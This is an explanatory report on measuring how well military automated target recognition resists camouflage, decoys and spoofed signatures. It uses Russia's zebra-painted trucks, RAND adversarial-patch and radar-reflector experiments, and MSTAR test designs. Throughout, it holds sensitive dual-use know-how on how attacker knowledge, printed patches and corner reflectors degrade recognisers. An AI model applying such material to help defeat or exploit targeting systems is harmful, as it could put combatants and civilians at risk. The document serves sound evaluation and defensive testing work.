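# Measuring how well automated target recognition withstands camouflage, decoys and spoofed signatures

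## How target recognition works and how it is deceived

Automated target recognition (ATR) is software that finds military objects in sensor data and assigns each to a class, such as tank, truck or aircraft. The data come from a camera, a thermal imager or a radar, usually on an aircraft, a drone or a missile. Radar operators in the Second World War did this task by listening to echoes turned into sound and judging whether they came from a bomber or a fighter. Later systems compared measurements with a stored library of known targets. Many now use neural networks, which are programs trained on large sets of labelled images.

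An adversary who expects automated target recognition can alter real targets, put out false ones or imitate the signal a target gives off. Accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to accuracy against these deceptions, so testers have to include them in the test and count the errors.

### The striped trucks

In the last days of May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks painted black and white began to circulate on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks and at least two designs, roughly straight zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls. The paint covered most outer surfaces, including wheels and tyres. Newdick could not tell whether the white was painted over black or over the standard dark green.

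Russia's purpose in painting zebra stripes on its trucks in Ukraine has to be inferred, but there is good evidence that it was to confuse drones. Ukraine was sending drones against supply trucks far behind the front, including the American-made Hornet, which uses image recognition to find targets. A Russian military blogger captioned one photograph as an attempt to confuse drone guidance. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a republished France 24 article, reports that James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare specialist at Cornell University, thought this was "almost certainly" the purpose. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin says that the paint pushes vehicles "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the images used to train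 the classifier.

The people closest to the fighting doubted that the stripes work. One of the Russian bloggers expected them to have no effect on modern algorithms, but added that this could only be tested in combat. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) that the paint would not save the trucks from burning. An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps told Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, that Russia had no effective countermeasure so far. Both Ukrainians had an obvious interest in saying so, and neither gave figures. Even when a drone hits a striped truck, the paint may have defeated the software, because a human operator can still spot the truck on the screen.

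The photographs show the stripes but not whether they affect recognition. Measuring that would require running the same software on the same kind of truck with and without stripes, at matching distances, angles and light, and comparing how often it reports the truck correctly. None of the June reports contains such a comparison. Counting wrecks would not replace it, because a surviving truck may never have passed under a drone. The photographs also differ from the images the software would process. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) puts the distance at which the Hornet acquires a target at 300 to 500 metres on average. At that distance, a truck fills far fewer pixels than in a snapshot, and narrow stripes may blur together.

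### From image to report

Suppose a Ural truck, unpainted for now, drives into view of such a drone. The Hornet's manufacturer does not disclose how its recogniser works, but the basic design of these systems is well known. The SPIE textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* divides it into a detector followed by a classifier.

The software receives the sensor's image as a grid of numbers, with one or more per pixel. It also receives side information, such as the drone's altitude and position and perhaps the range to the ground. The human operator may see a different version of the image. In one example from the chapter, the recogniser receives 14 bits per pixel at 120 frames a second, while the operator watches 8-bit video at 30. A change too faint to show on the operator's screen can therefore still alter the software's output.

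The detector searches the grid for patches that stand out from their surroundings and ranks them by how strongly they do so. It cuts a small rectangle, the region of interest, around each one. The truck is still only a candidate, and a sunlit rock may be another. The classifier then discards the candidates that look like background and labels the rest from a fixed tree of categories, which narrows from vehicle to truck to Ural. Many neural-network detectors do all this in one pass, but their output has the same form, a box with a class and a score.

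A classifier typically gives each available class a score, and the scores add up to 1. For the unpainted Ural, it might give 0.80 to truck, 0.12 to armoured personnel carrier and 0.08 to tank (these numbers are invented). The 0.80 looks like a probability, and engineers often call it the system's confidence, but it can be read that way only if the training images represent what the camera is now delivering. They do not represent a truck in paint that nobody had used before, and the textbook chapter warns that in such cases it is unclear what to expect of the recogniser.

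The operator's software shows only detections that score above a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.60, the Ural appears on the screen, but if stripes lower its truck score to 0.50, it does not, even though "truck" is still the best guess. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would bring the truck back, but it would also add false detections of rocks and sheds. The same paint can therefore deceive the same model at one threshold and fail at another.

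The operator receives a target report that gives at least a location, a class and an estimate of how likely the class is. Shumlianskyi writes that on the Hornet, on-screen prompts show the type of target and the operator chooses which target to engage. The Azov officer told Altman that the whole process can run without a person, but that the unit's policy is to leave the decision to the operator. For a tester, the errors the software makes alone are therefore a separate quantity from those the software and operator make together.

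Most deception happens in the scene itself, where paint, nets or a false vehicle change what reaches the sensor. Against radar, an adversary can also transmit signals that imitate echoes. The resulting errors may occur at different stages. A truck that blends into a tree line may never make the detector's list of candidates. A striped truck on an open road probably will, since it stands out more than a green one, so if the stripes cause an error, it is more likely to be in the classifier. The classifier can process only a limited number of candidates per image, and in an example from the textbook chapter, one detector needs a list of 8 to include 95 per cent of the targets while another needs 64. Enough conspicuous false objects could therefore push a real target off the list.

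### What each sensor responds to

A visible-light camera records reflected sunlight, so it responds to colour, brightness, texture and outline. Paint changes the first three directly and can break up the outline. The textbook chapter notes that camouflage patterns can make it hard to tell which pixels belong to a vehicle, depending on the colour and texture of the ground behind it, and that dark vehicles seen from overhead tend to merge with shadows. Stripes are most likely to work against the Hornet's two daytime cameras, one facing forward and one down.

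Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects emit according to their temperature and surface. Objects show up when they contrast with their surroundings, so a running engine and ground warmed by exhaust are visible, while other parts of the same vehicle may blend into the background. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops can’t hide from Ukraine’s killer night drones*, a Russian field manual tells soldiers to cool their thermal capes outdoors before wearing them, because a cape warmer than the night landscape reveals its wearer. Ordinary paints of different colours emit heat about equally well, so Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares, expected the stripes to offer very little protection where thermal imaging is the main method of detection. The paint could still have some effect, because dark paint warms more in the sun than white paint. Nick Reynolds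 of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, listed as an open question whether the paint itself reduces the thermal signature. For the Hornet, Shumlianskyi mentions only Russian reports, from early spring 2026, of an experimental thermal camera.

Radar sends out radio pulses and records the echoes. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes gathered along the sensor's path into an image, and it works at night and through cloud. The echoes depend on shape, material and angle, and flat metal faces and inside corners return strong ones. Testers calibrate radars with a corner reflector, a simple metal fitting that can return a far stronger echo than its size suggests. Painting zebra stripes on a vehicle leaves its SAR image practically unchanged, because ordinary paint is a fraction of a millimetre thick and the wavelengths commonly used to image vehicles are centimetres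 long. A vehicle tucked into a tree line, however, is hard to outline in SAR whatever its colour.

A test result therefore applies only to the sensor that produced it. Drones that combine a daylight camera with a thermal one complicate matters further. Reynolds said the outcome for the trucks would depend partly on how the two cameras work together.

### Misses, wrong classes and false targets

A recogniser can miss a real target, report it under the wrong class, or raise a false alarm by reporting a target where there is none. Camouflage is meant to cause a miss or a wrong class, and a decoy is meant to cause a false alarm. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) describes one of the cheapest kinds of decoy, aircraft outlines that Russian forces have painted on the ground at their bases. A spoofed signature can serve either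 purpose, by giving a real vehicle the signal of something else or by producing the signal of a vehicle that does not exist.

The effect of a classification error depends on the mission. The Azov officer described intelligence staff setting priorities by vehicle type and cargo. If the software labels a fuel tanker as a tank, the operator still has a military target on the screen, but the operator may pass over a tanker labelled as a civilian bus, which in practice has the same effect as failing to detect it.

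Testers also have to decide beforehand how to apply these categories, such as whether a civilian truck of the same make as a military one counts as a correct detection or a false alarm. The textbook chapter leaves this to each project, and lists detections on decoys as a separate term that a project may add to its scoring. It also mentions that the record of true targets may exempt those that are out of range, mostly hidden or under camouflage netting, so that missing them does not lower the recogniser's score. That rule is fair for ordinary performance tests, but in a test of camouflage it would remove the misses that the test is meant to count.

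### Why a network can fail where a person does not

A person looking at the photographs recognises the trucks and sees their odd paint as something separate. A neural network has no built-in way to separate the two. It converts pixels into measures of edges, textures and colour contrasts, combines these into measures of larger parts, and weights the results to produce a score for each class. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels. Any feature that helps to tell the classes apart in the training images can gain weight, whether or not a person would consider it essential to a truck. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, whose remarks Euromaidan Press summarises, pointed out that Russian vehicles often share camouflage schemes and markings, and that these become part of the learned pattern. Covering them removes some of the evidence the network uses to classify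 a vehicle as a truck.

This dependence on very specific features is usually called "brittleness", according to the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). For example, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying an aircraft from above when there are tyres on its wings. Russian bombers had appeared with tyres on them the year before. The fixed set of classes makes the problem worse, because a classifier with no "other" category has to divide its total score among the classes it has, however strange the object.

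The naval history of dazzle paint is weak evidence that it can fool image recognition. British ships wore it from 1917 to make it harder for submarine officers to estimate their speed and heading from visual cues such as mast height. Image recognition does not use those measurements, as the trade outlet Defense Express noted in a report cited by UNITED24 Media's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. If stripes defeat a classifier, they therefore do so for a different reason.

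De Cubber and Humphreys both explain the trucks' striped paint as a way to give them an appearance absent from the training data. A program creates an adversarial pattern by repeatedly running a recognition model and adjusting the pattern to cause errors. This requires access to the model or a surrogate, and the pattern may be much less effective against a model with other weights. Painting stripes on a truck requires no model, but the painter has to guess what the enemy's training data lacks.

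A good score on striped trucks means little until the tester knows whether the training set included striped trucks. If the system scores well against a computed pattern, the computation may just have been weak or aimed at the wrong model.

They also differ in how long they stay effective. In *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple reports that AI experts think any vivid pattern will work only for a short time, and Humphreys estimated that retraining would take thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles. The painters can then change the design, and Newdick thought it unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of new ones. Against a computed pattern, retraining may help until the adversary repeats the computation on the new model. Retraining may also cause false alarms, since Marijan warned that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag things that merely resemble it,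 such as a logo on a civilian vehicle.

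## Choosing the adversary and the operating conditions to test

To test the striped trucks properly, the testers first have to define the adversary and the operating conditions, because the result will apply only to those. Defining the adversary means specifying what the painters want, what they know about the drone's software and what they can afford. The operating conditions are the distances, angles and light in which the software must find the truck.

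### Writing a threat specification

A threat specification is a short written description of the simulated adversary. It sets the adversary's goal, access level (how much the adversary knows about the system), allowed physical changes, and available time and money. A specification for the striped trucks might look like this, with invented limits on time and cost.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | The recogniser reports no military vehicle at the truck's position, at the threshold the operator uses |
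| Access level | General knowledge only: the drone carries a daylight camera and software that finds trucks |
| Permitted changes | Paint on any outer surface except glass and lights; no added structures |
| Time | One day of work per truck; the paint must stay effective for a month |
| Cost | 200 dollars per truck |

How the specification words the adversary's goal can determine the result. If it asked only for a wrong class, a truck labelled as a tank would count as a success for the painters, although the operator would still attack it. Specifying which changes are permitted matters just as much, because otherwise the easiest way to beat the recogniser is to park the truck in a barn.

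The RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) estimates that a defender who notices a deception needs days to weeks to develop a countermeasure and hours to send out new software. A deception that takes a month to prepare may therefore work for only a few days. The report advises the US Department of Defense to ask of each system whether an enemy wants to interfere with it, what the enemy could plausibly do, what that would cost, and what a remedy would cost the defender.

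### What the adversary knows

With white-box access, the adversary has an exact copy of the recognition model, including its architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and weights. Grey-box access means partial knowledge, such as the training images without the weights. With black-box access, the adversary cannot look inside the model but can submit images and read the answers, as someone could with a captured drone that still worked. With hidden-box access, the adversary cannot query the model and knows only roughly what the system does, so they have to design the deception by guesswork or against a surrogate (a stand-in model). The Russian painters probably had hidden-box access, unless somebody had recovered a working Hornet.

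Authors use these words differently. Zhang and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker with no access at all to the model, so readers of any black-box study have to check whether the attacker could submit images to the model. DARPA, the US military's research agency, also uses access levels in the field trials described in a later section.

In a white-box test, the testers play an adversary with full access to the recogniser. If skilled testers cannot fool it within the permitted changes, a less informed enemy probably cannot either, provided the testers tried adaptive attacks, which are deceptions redesigned around the particular defence. If they do fool it, they have shown that a weakness exists, but not that an enemy could find it.

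In a black-box test, a successful attack is more informative than a failed one because it shows that secrecy does not protect the system, whereas a failure may only mean that the testers guessed badly. The result also depends on how many images the testers could submit, so the specification should set a limit. Grey-box tests are worth running in pairs that differ in one piece of knowledge given to the testers, because the difference in score estimates how much leaking that piece would weaken the system.

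In a small experiment of this kind, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to sort CIFAR-10, a public collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, into ten classes such as car, dog and ship. The network classified 73 per cent of unaltered images correctly. They then simulated attackers who had different amounts of knowledge but used the same method, which calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error.

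| What the attacker had | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| An exact copy of the model | 8% |
| The training data and the architecture | 10% |
| The training data but the wrong architecture | 16% |
| The architecture but other training data | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |
| Neither, and only blurred training images | 20% |

Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10 per cent of the time, so the best-informed attackers made the network useless. Hiding everything about the model from the attackers reduced the 65-percentage-point loss in accuracy by only 10 to 12 points.

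Applying those figures to a military system would be rash. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary from case to case, and suggest that the CIFAR-10 images may be so alike that an attacker's surrogate closely resembles the real model. An enemy photographing vehicles with a different camera in a different country would probably build a worse surrogate. Every attacker in the experiment could also change every pixel, which is much harder than guessing the architecture.

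### Pixel changes and objects in the field

An adversary has to get into the computers between the sensor and the recogniser to change the pixels of a stored image. Zhang and colleagues note that anybody with that access could launch more destructive attacks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that, with such access, ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than computed patterns. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks. A threat specification should therefore state whether the adversary is inside the network. If not, it should permit only changes that somebody could make in the scene, such as paint, printed patterns, nets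 and reflectors, or signals that they could transmit at the sensor.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of change. They trained three detectors on different sets of overhead images. Using full knowledge of each detector, they computed adversarial patches, which are patterns that cover a limited area. When they digitally pasted the patches into images from the training sets, detection fell to nearly zero. They then printed the patches, fixed them to a Jeep or laid them along its route, and filmed it by drone from up to 400 feet as it drove through desert and dense foliage.

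The printed patches worked only at close range. In sample frames from 100 feet up, the detectors split the Jeep into two objects. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the effect disappeared. The desert also made detection harder, because two of the three training sets consisted of satellite images of towns. One detector often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. But all three detectors located the unpatched Jeep in most frames, so the unfamiliar landscape cannot fully explain the results with patches.

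From this, Zhang and colleagues concluded that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work against distant surveillance aircraft, which was not feasible for a moving vehicle. They also calculated that if a patch fooled the recogniser in 99 per cent of video frames, at 30 frames a second the recogniser would still be right once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to track a vehicle.

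The calculation assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, which is unlikely because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical. Over ten minutes, an attack that succeeds in 99 per cent of frames leaves six seconds of correct ones, and these could all come in one stretch as the truck rounds a bend. The football-field estimate also depends on distance, and one of the RAND scenarios puts the aircraft 250 kilometres away. The Hornet acquires its targets at a few hundred metres and then closes in, so a pattern too fine for its camera to see at first may become visible on the final approach.

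For radar, the team used a computer to add reflections from corner reflectors, metal fittings that return a strong echo. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a detector score from 0 to 1 that combines missed objects and false detections, averaged over classes. The score was 0.57 on unaltered scenes, 0.32 with a reflector on each vehicle, and 0.57 with the reflectors scattered at random. It recovered to 0.56 after retraining on vehicles with reflectors at their centre, but the recovery might not extend to other placements.

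An experiment with voice recordings supports the report's broader claim that cruder methods are often cheaper and more effective. A speaker-identification system was right 82 per cent of the time on clean recordings and 70 per cent on recordings with a computed disturbance. Simply lowering the sampling rate cut accuracy to 32 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the crude method, because the computed disturbance was aimed at a model that transcribes speech rather than one that identifies speakers. The result is still a good reason to test a plain net or a coat of mud alongside any computed pattern.

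RAND concluded overall that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The evidence is reasonably good for patches seen from far away but limited for small drones at close range, and the report does not cover decoys.

### Standard and extended conditions

An operating condition is any state of the target, sensor or surroundings that can change performance. The most developed method for choosing which conditions to test comes from Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR), a 1990s US radar programme that DARPA funded and an Air Force laboratory managed. The system was meant to recognise vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images by using computer models to predict what each vehicle should look like. Its developers hoped this would let it handle situations for which nobody had collected training images,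 so the evaluators needed a way to test whether it could.

The MSTAR program divided its test conditions by how much they differ from the training data. In the standard operating condition, the test images closely resemble the training images. Researchers who use the public MSTAR data today usually train on images taken at a depression angle (the radar's downward viewing angle) of 17 degrees and test at 15 degrees. Extended operating conditions differ more from the training data. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) lists changes in viewing angle, turned turrets and other moved parts, different equipment, partial concealment, and differences between vehicles of the same class. For its extended tests, *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) still trains at 17 degrees but tests at 30 and 45 degrees, or on other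 versions of two of the vehicles.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports that neural networks now score about 99 per cent in the standard condition. That score is very weak evidence of how well they handle camouflage. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a larger set of radar images, argues that MSTAR images were taken in conditions so ideal that high scores on them cannot show that the problem is solved.

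The programme's evaluators also distinguished accuracy, robustness, extensibility and utility, according to how the test data relate to the training data and to the conditions that the system models (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1997, *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts*). In practice, a tester can treat accuracy as the score in conditions that the training images cover, and extensibility as how well that score holds up in conditions that the training images lack but the designers intended the system to handle, such as a turret at a new angle.

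An earlier MSTAR report, *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1995), sorts everything that shapes an image into three groups. Class factors, such as the type of vehicle, are what the system is trying to determine. Known factors, such as the depression angle, are available to it from the start. Noise factors, such as dents, are unknown, and the system does not try to determine them. The measurements that a recogniser takes from an image are robust if noise factors change them little.

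Under this scheme, zebra paint and camouflage nets are both noise factors. *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* (Dudgeon, 1998) lists radar-scattering nets alongside fuel drums, tow cables and shovels as things that alter a tank's signature. Dents occur by chance, so an average over all conditions is a fair summary of their effect. But an adversary chooses the net, and one who knows which conditions are worst for the recogniser will try to create them. Testers therefore need results for each condition as well as the average.

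### One condition at a time, then several together

The simplest way to measure a condition's effect is to change only that condition. In *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross arranged public MSTAR data into ten test "missions" that largely follow this approach. Each has 120 small images, and the recogniser has to decide whether each image contains a target. In the baseline mission, 40 per cent of the images show various versions of the T-72 tank, 10 per cent show a metal test object that might be mistaken for a target, and 50 per cent show background. One mission changes only the background, to isolated man-made objects such as small buildings. Two others change only the proportion of targets, to 60 or 30 per cent. The hardest mission combines the difficult man-made background with several types of combat vehicle and adds a truck and a bulldozer as distractors.

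If a recogniser does well on the baseline and badly on the mission with the difficult background, the background is the likely cause. A poor score on the hardest mission can't be explained as simply, but it may reveal failures that no single change would produce.

In *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Higdon (2001) examined how large such failures could be. According to Higdon, evaluators usually changed one condition and reset it before changing the next, so they seldom tested combinations. Higdon simulated a recogniser facing a tank with three possible changes: a turned turret, camouflage, and a revetment (a protective bank or wall that hides part of the vehicle). Each combination had 40 simulated images. The last column of the table shows the detection rate that a tester would predict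 by adding the losses from the single changes.

| Condition | Detected | Predicted from single changes |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 98% | |
| Turret turned | 88% | |
| Camouflage | 80% | |
| Revetment | 78% | |
| Turret and camouflage | 73% | 70% |
| Turret and revetment | 68% | 68% |
| Camouflage and revetment | 48% | 60% |
| All three | 13% | 50% |

Individually, the changes lowered the detection rate by 10, 18 and 20 percentage points. If these effects added up, all three changes together would lower it by 48 points, to 50 per cent. The simulated recogniser detected 13 per cent. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one condition depends on another. A real recogniser could behave this way if it used several features of a tank and could still detect the tank with any one of them missing, but not with all of them missing.

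Higdon also simulated a second recogniser, which detected 85 per cent of unaltered tanks. Based on the sum of its losses from each change alone, it should have equalled or beaten the first recogniser in every combination. In the simulated tests, it did worse with all three pairs of changes and better only with all three changes together, when it detected 33 per cent of tanks. A buyer who relied on the single-change tests could have picked the wrong recogniser for most combinations.

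These results prove that tests of single changes could not have revealed the interactions in the simulation. Because Higdon wrote those interactions in, we can't conclude that real recognisers behave so badly.

### A design with 144 cells

As a remedy, Higdon recommends a factorial design, in which testers try every combination. Each thing they vary is a factor, each setting is a level, and each combination of levels is a cell. Suppose they test three deceptions on a Ural truck (straight stripes, leaf-like swirls and a net) at four ranges, from six angles around the truck, in sunshine and under cloud. The full design has 3 × 4 × 6 × 2 = 144 cells.

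Changing one factor at a time from a single starting cell would take only 12 cells: the starting cell, two more deceptions, three more ranges, five more angles and one more lighting state. It would leave out the other 132 cells, where two or more factors differ from the starting cell. If the stripes worked only from the side at long range, the testers might miss the effect.

As a compromise, testers can use a fractional design, which runs a chosen part of the full design, spread so that every level of each factor is still tested with many levels of the others. For example, they could number the ranges 1 to 4 and the angles 1 to 6, then film in sunshine when the sum of the two numbers is even and under cloud when it is odd. Every deception still appears at every combination of range and angle, but in only one kind of light at each. That takes 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 cells, half the full design.

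However, this design makes some effects impossible to tell apart. For example, range 4 and angle 2 add up to 6, so the testers film that cell only in sunshine. If the stripes hide the truck there, the combination of range and angle may be enough, or the stripes may also need sunshine. The same problem affects the comparison of sunshine with cloud across the whole test, because the sunny cells have different combinations of range and angle from the cloudy ones. In statistical terms, the effect of lighting is aliased with part of the interaction between range and angle.

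This half is still a sensible choice for a deception test. All three deceptions are tested under the same 24 combinations of range, angle and light, so the comparison between them is fair. The way a deception's effect changes with range, or with angle, can be confused only with interactions among three or more factors, which are usually smaller. They are not always smaller, as Higdon's simulation shows, so testers should run some of the omitted cells if a result looks odd.

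Cutting further soon leaves too few cells to estimate all the single effects and two-factor interactions. A factor with *n* levels has *n* − 1 single effects, so the four factors here have 2 + 3 + 5 + 1 = 11. Multiplying these four numbers in pairs and adding the products gives 41 two-factor interactions. With the overall average, that makes 53 unknowns, which no set of 36 cells can determine. Higdon says incorrectly that 16 of the 128 combinations of seven two-level factors are enough to estimate all the single effects and two-factor interactions. There are 7 single effects and 21 interactions, and 16 cells can estimate at most 15 effects besides the average.

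Testers can also work in stages. Higdon describes a programme for seven factors that starts with 16 conditions to find out which factors matter, continues with 36 to measure four of them properly, and ends with about 11 to examine the two most complicated. The total is about 63 conditions, compared with 78,125 for every combination of seven factors at five levels. However, the first stage may discard a factor that matters only in combination with another. The next section covers how many images each condition needs.

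Whichever cells the testers choose, they should know how far each level is from the training data. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* compared 14 sets of training angles while holding the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy depended on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle, and the number of training angles made no difference. Six evenly spaced test angles may therefore be easy or hard, depending on where the training angles were.

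### Keeping the test data independent

A recogniser can score well on a vehicle because it has learned what the type looks like, or because its training set included that particular vehicle. The public MSTAR data make these two explanations hard to tell apart. They cover 11 types of object but only 23 individual objects. Eleven of these are T-72 tanks, three are BMP-2 infantry vehicles, and the other nine types have one example each. For those nine types, training on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and testing on images taken at 15 degrees puts the same object in both sets, seen from almost the same direction.

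Individual vehicles of the same type differ in their radar signatures. Worrell, Parker and Bryant report that earlier work, which trained on some variants of a vehicle and tested on others, found considerable variation within certain classes. The usual precaution is to divide the data by serial number, so that no individual vehicle appears in both training and testing. Wise and colleagues use an extreme version of this split. Their initial training set contains 72 images of a single T-72, number 132, and most of the missions include other tanks of the same type.

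Training and test images should show different places as well as different vehicles, because a network can use the background to identify a vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* points out that the ground around each vehicle in MSTAR can help a network in this way. It proposes testing the network on images of the background alone, then of the vehicle alone, to see how much accuracy remains. In a camouflage test, a network that recognises a tank by the grass under it will still do so when the tank is covered with a net, and the testers will wrongly conclude that the network can cope with nets. Each video pass should go entirely into the training set or the test set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

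The test images should be sequestered, meaning that developers have no access to them before the test. The AdaptSAPS images are all public, which makes them useful for research, but results on them are weak evidence for a purchasing decision because a developer could have tuned a product to them. Ross and Mossing (1999), in *MSTAR evaluation methodology*, list independent evaluation among the critical lessons of the programme's first three years of tests. For deception tests, evaluators should also withhold the deceptions, including the exact stripe pattern.

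### Why every deception needs a matched control

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test in which a recogniser failed badly without anyone trying to deceive it. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Simpson said the experimental program first performed well on data from a sensor used to look for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It was then given data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above, and was right about 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data.

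The test could not show how much the change of viewpoint contributed to the failure, because the sensor and the number of missiles changed as well. Viewpoint is the most obvious explanation, and Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator whom the article cites, attributes such failures to training data drawn too heavily from one vantage point. Simpson did not say how many images were involved. Military Times wrote in 2026 that the system had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", which goes further than Simpson's description of an experimental test.

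Suppose the missiles in the second set had been under camouflage nets and the recogniser had again been right 25 per cent of the time. Anyone comparing this with the good score on the first set would have attributed the whole drop to the nets. A run with the second sensor and no nets would have given the same 25 per cent, showing that the nets had no effect. The recogniser's confidence would not have helped anyone spot the mistake, since it was high anyway.

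Every deception test therefore needs a matched control, which is the same test without the deception, down to the background, software version and threshold. In the Ural example, the full design needs 48 control cells, one for each combination of range, angle and light, and all three deceptions can share them. That brings the total to 192 cells, or 96 for the half design. The controls also show where a deception test is pointless. If the recogniser finds only a quarter of the plain trucks in a cell, the paint can't lower accuracy much further, so a small drop does not mean that the recogniser resists it.

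Matching is harder with paint than with a net, because a crew can remove a net between two passes of the drone but can't repaint a truck that quickly. The testers therefore need a second truck of the same model, and the two may differ in ways that affect the recogniser. To check for this, they can film both trucks before painting stripes on one. If the recogniser finds one truck more easily than the other, they can subtract that difference from the result after painting, or swap which truck is striped and repeat the test.

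## Measures of accuracy under deception and their uncertainty

With matched controls, testers photograph each vehicle twice from the same position, once plain and once camouflaged. In an invented example with 200 such pairs, the recogniser names the vehicle correctly in 180 of the plain images and 126 of the camouflaged ones. Testers can then sort the pairs by whether the recogniser was correct on both images, only the plain one, only the camouflaged one, or neither.

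| | Recognised with camouflage | Not recognised with camouflage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised plain | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Not recognised plain | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 126 | 74 | 200 |

The recogniser identified 60 vehicles only when they were plain and 6 only when they were camouflaged. Camouflage can help recognition when a plain vehicle scores just below the threshold, because a slight change in colour or light can push the score over it.

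### Accuracy and loss

Clean accuracy is the fraction of plain images classified correctly, here 180/200 or 90 per cent. Accuracy under attack is the same fraction for the camouflaged images, 126/200 or 63 per cent. The absolute loss is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, 27 percentage points. The relative loss is the absolute loss divided by clean accuracy, 27/90 or 30 per cent.

All of these measures can hide a failure on one class. If 180 of the vehicles were trucks and 20 were tanks, a recogniser that called everything a truck would have a clean accuracy of 90 per cent, and no camouflage could reduce it. An overall rate also assumes that the mix of classes in the test matches the mix in the field, as *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out. Testers should therefore also report results for each class.

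The absolute loss in accuracy can make a weak system look robust. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, published with a software library for testing models against attacks, gives an example. On 20 simulated overhead images, a computed patch cut the share of objects that a detector found and named correctly from 68 to 57 per cent. With a defence added, the share fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The loss was smaller with the defence, 9 points instead of 11, but the defended detector found fewer objects with or without the patch. The defence did cut false detections in the patched images from about 17 per image to 9.

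Testers also cannot tell from a loss alone whether the pattern caused it. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, digitally pasted patches onto car roofs in aerial images. A computed patch lowered the detector's mAP from 56 to 6 per cent, but a random pattern in the same place lowered it to 20. About 36 of the 50 points lost therefore came from covering the roof at all. To find out what zebra stripes add, testers would need a third truck in some other new paint.

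### One set of images, several attack success rates

Here, the attack success rate is the share of targets recognised without the deception that the recogniser misses or misnames when the deception is present. For the 200 pairs, the rate is 60/180, or 33 per cent, but other definitions give different rates for the same images.

| What counts as a success | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lost vehicles, out of those recognised plain | 60/180 | 33% |
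| Lost vehicles, out of all vehicles | 60/200 | 30% |
| All failures with camouflage, out of all vehicles | 74/200 | 37% |
| Failures with camouflage minus failures without it | 74/200 − 20/200 | 27 points |

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) divides the number of undetected pedestrians by the total number of pedestrians. This counts people whom the detector would have missed anyway as successes for the clothing. The error is probably small there, because the detectors gave pedestrians in ordinary clothes very high confidence scores. It could be large for distant trucks. If a recogniser misses half of the uncamouflaged trucks under some test conditions, a net that has no effect will still have a success rate of 50 per cent.

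To avoid this, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, subtract the failures that occur without a patch and call the result the attack gain. It equals the absolute loss, so newly exposed vehicles cancel out newly hidden ones. A paint scheme that hid 60 vehicles and exposed 60 others would have an attack gain of zero. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) defines the rate as successful adversarial examples divided by all adversarial examples. That could be either 30 or 37 per cent here, depending on whether an image that failed anyway counts as a success.

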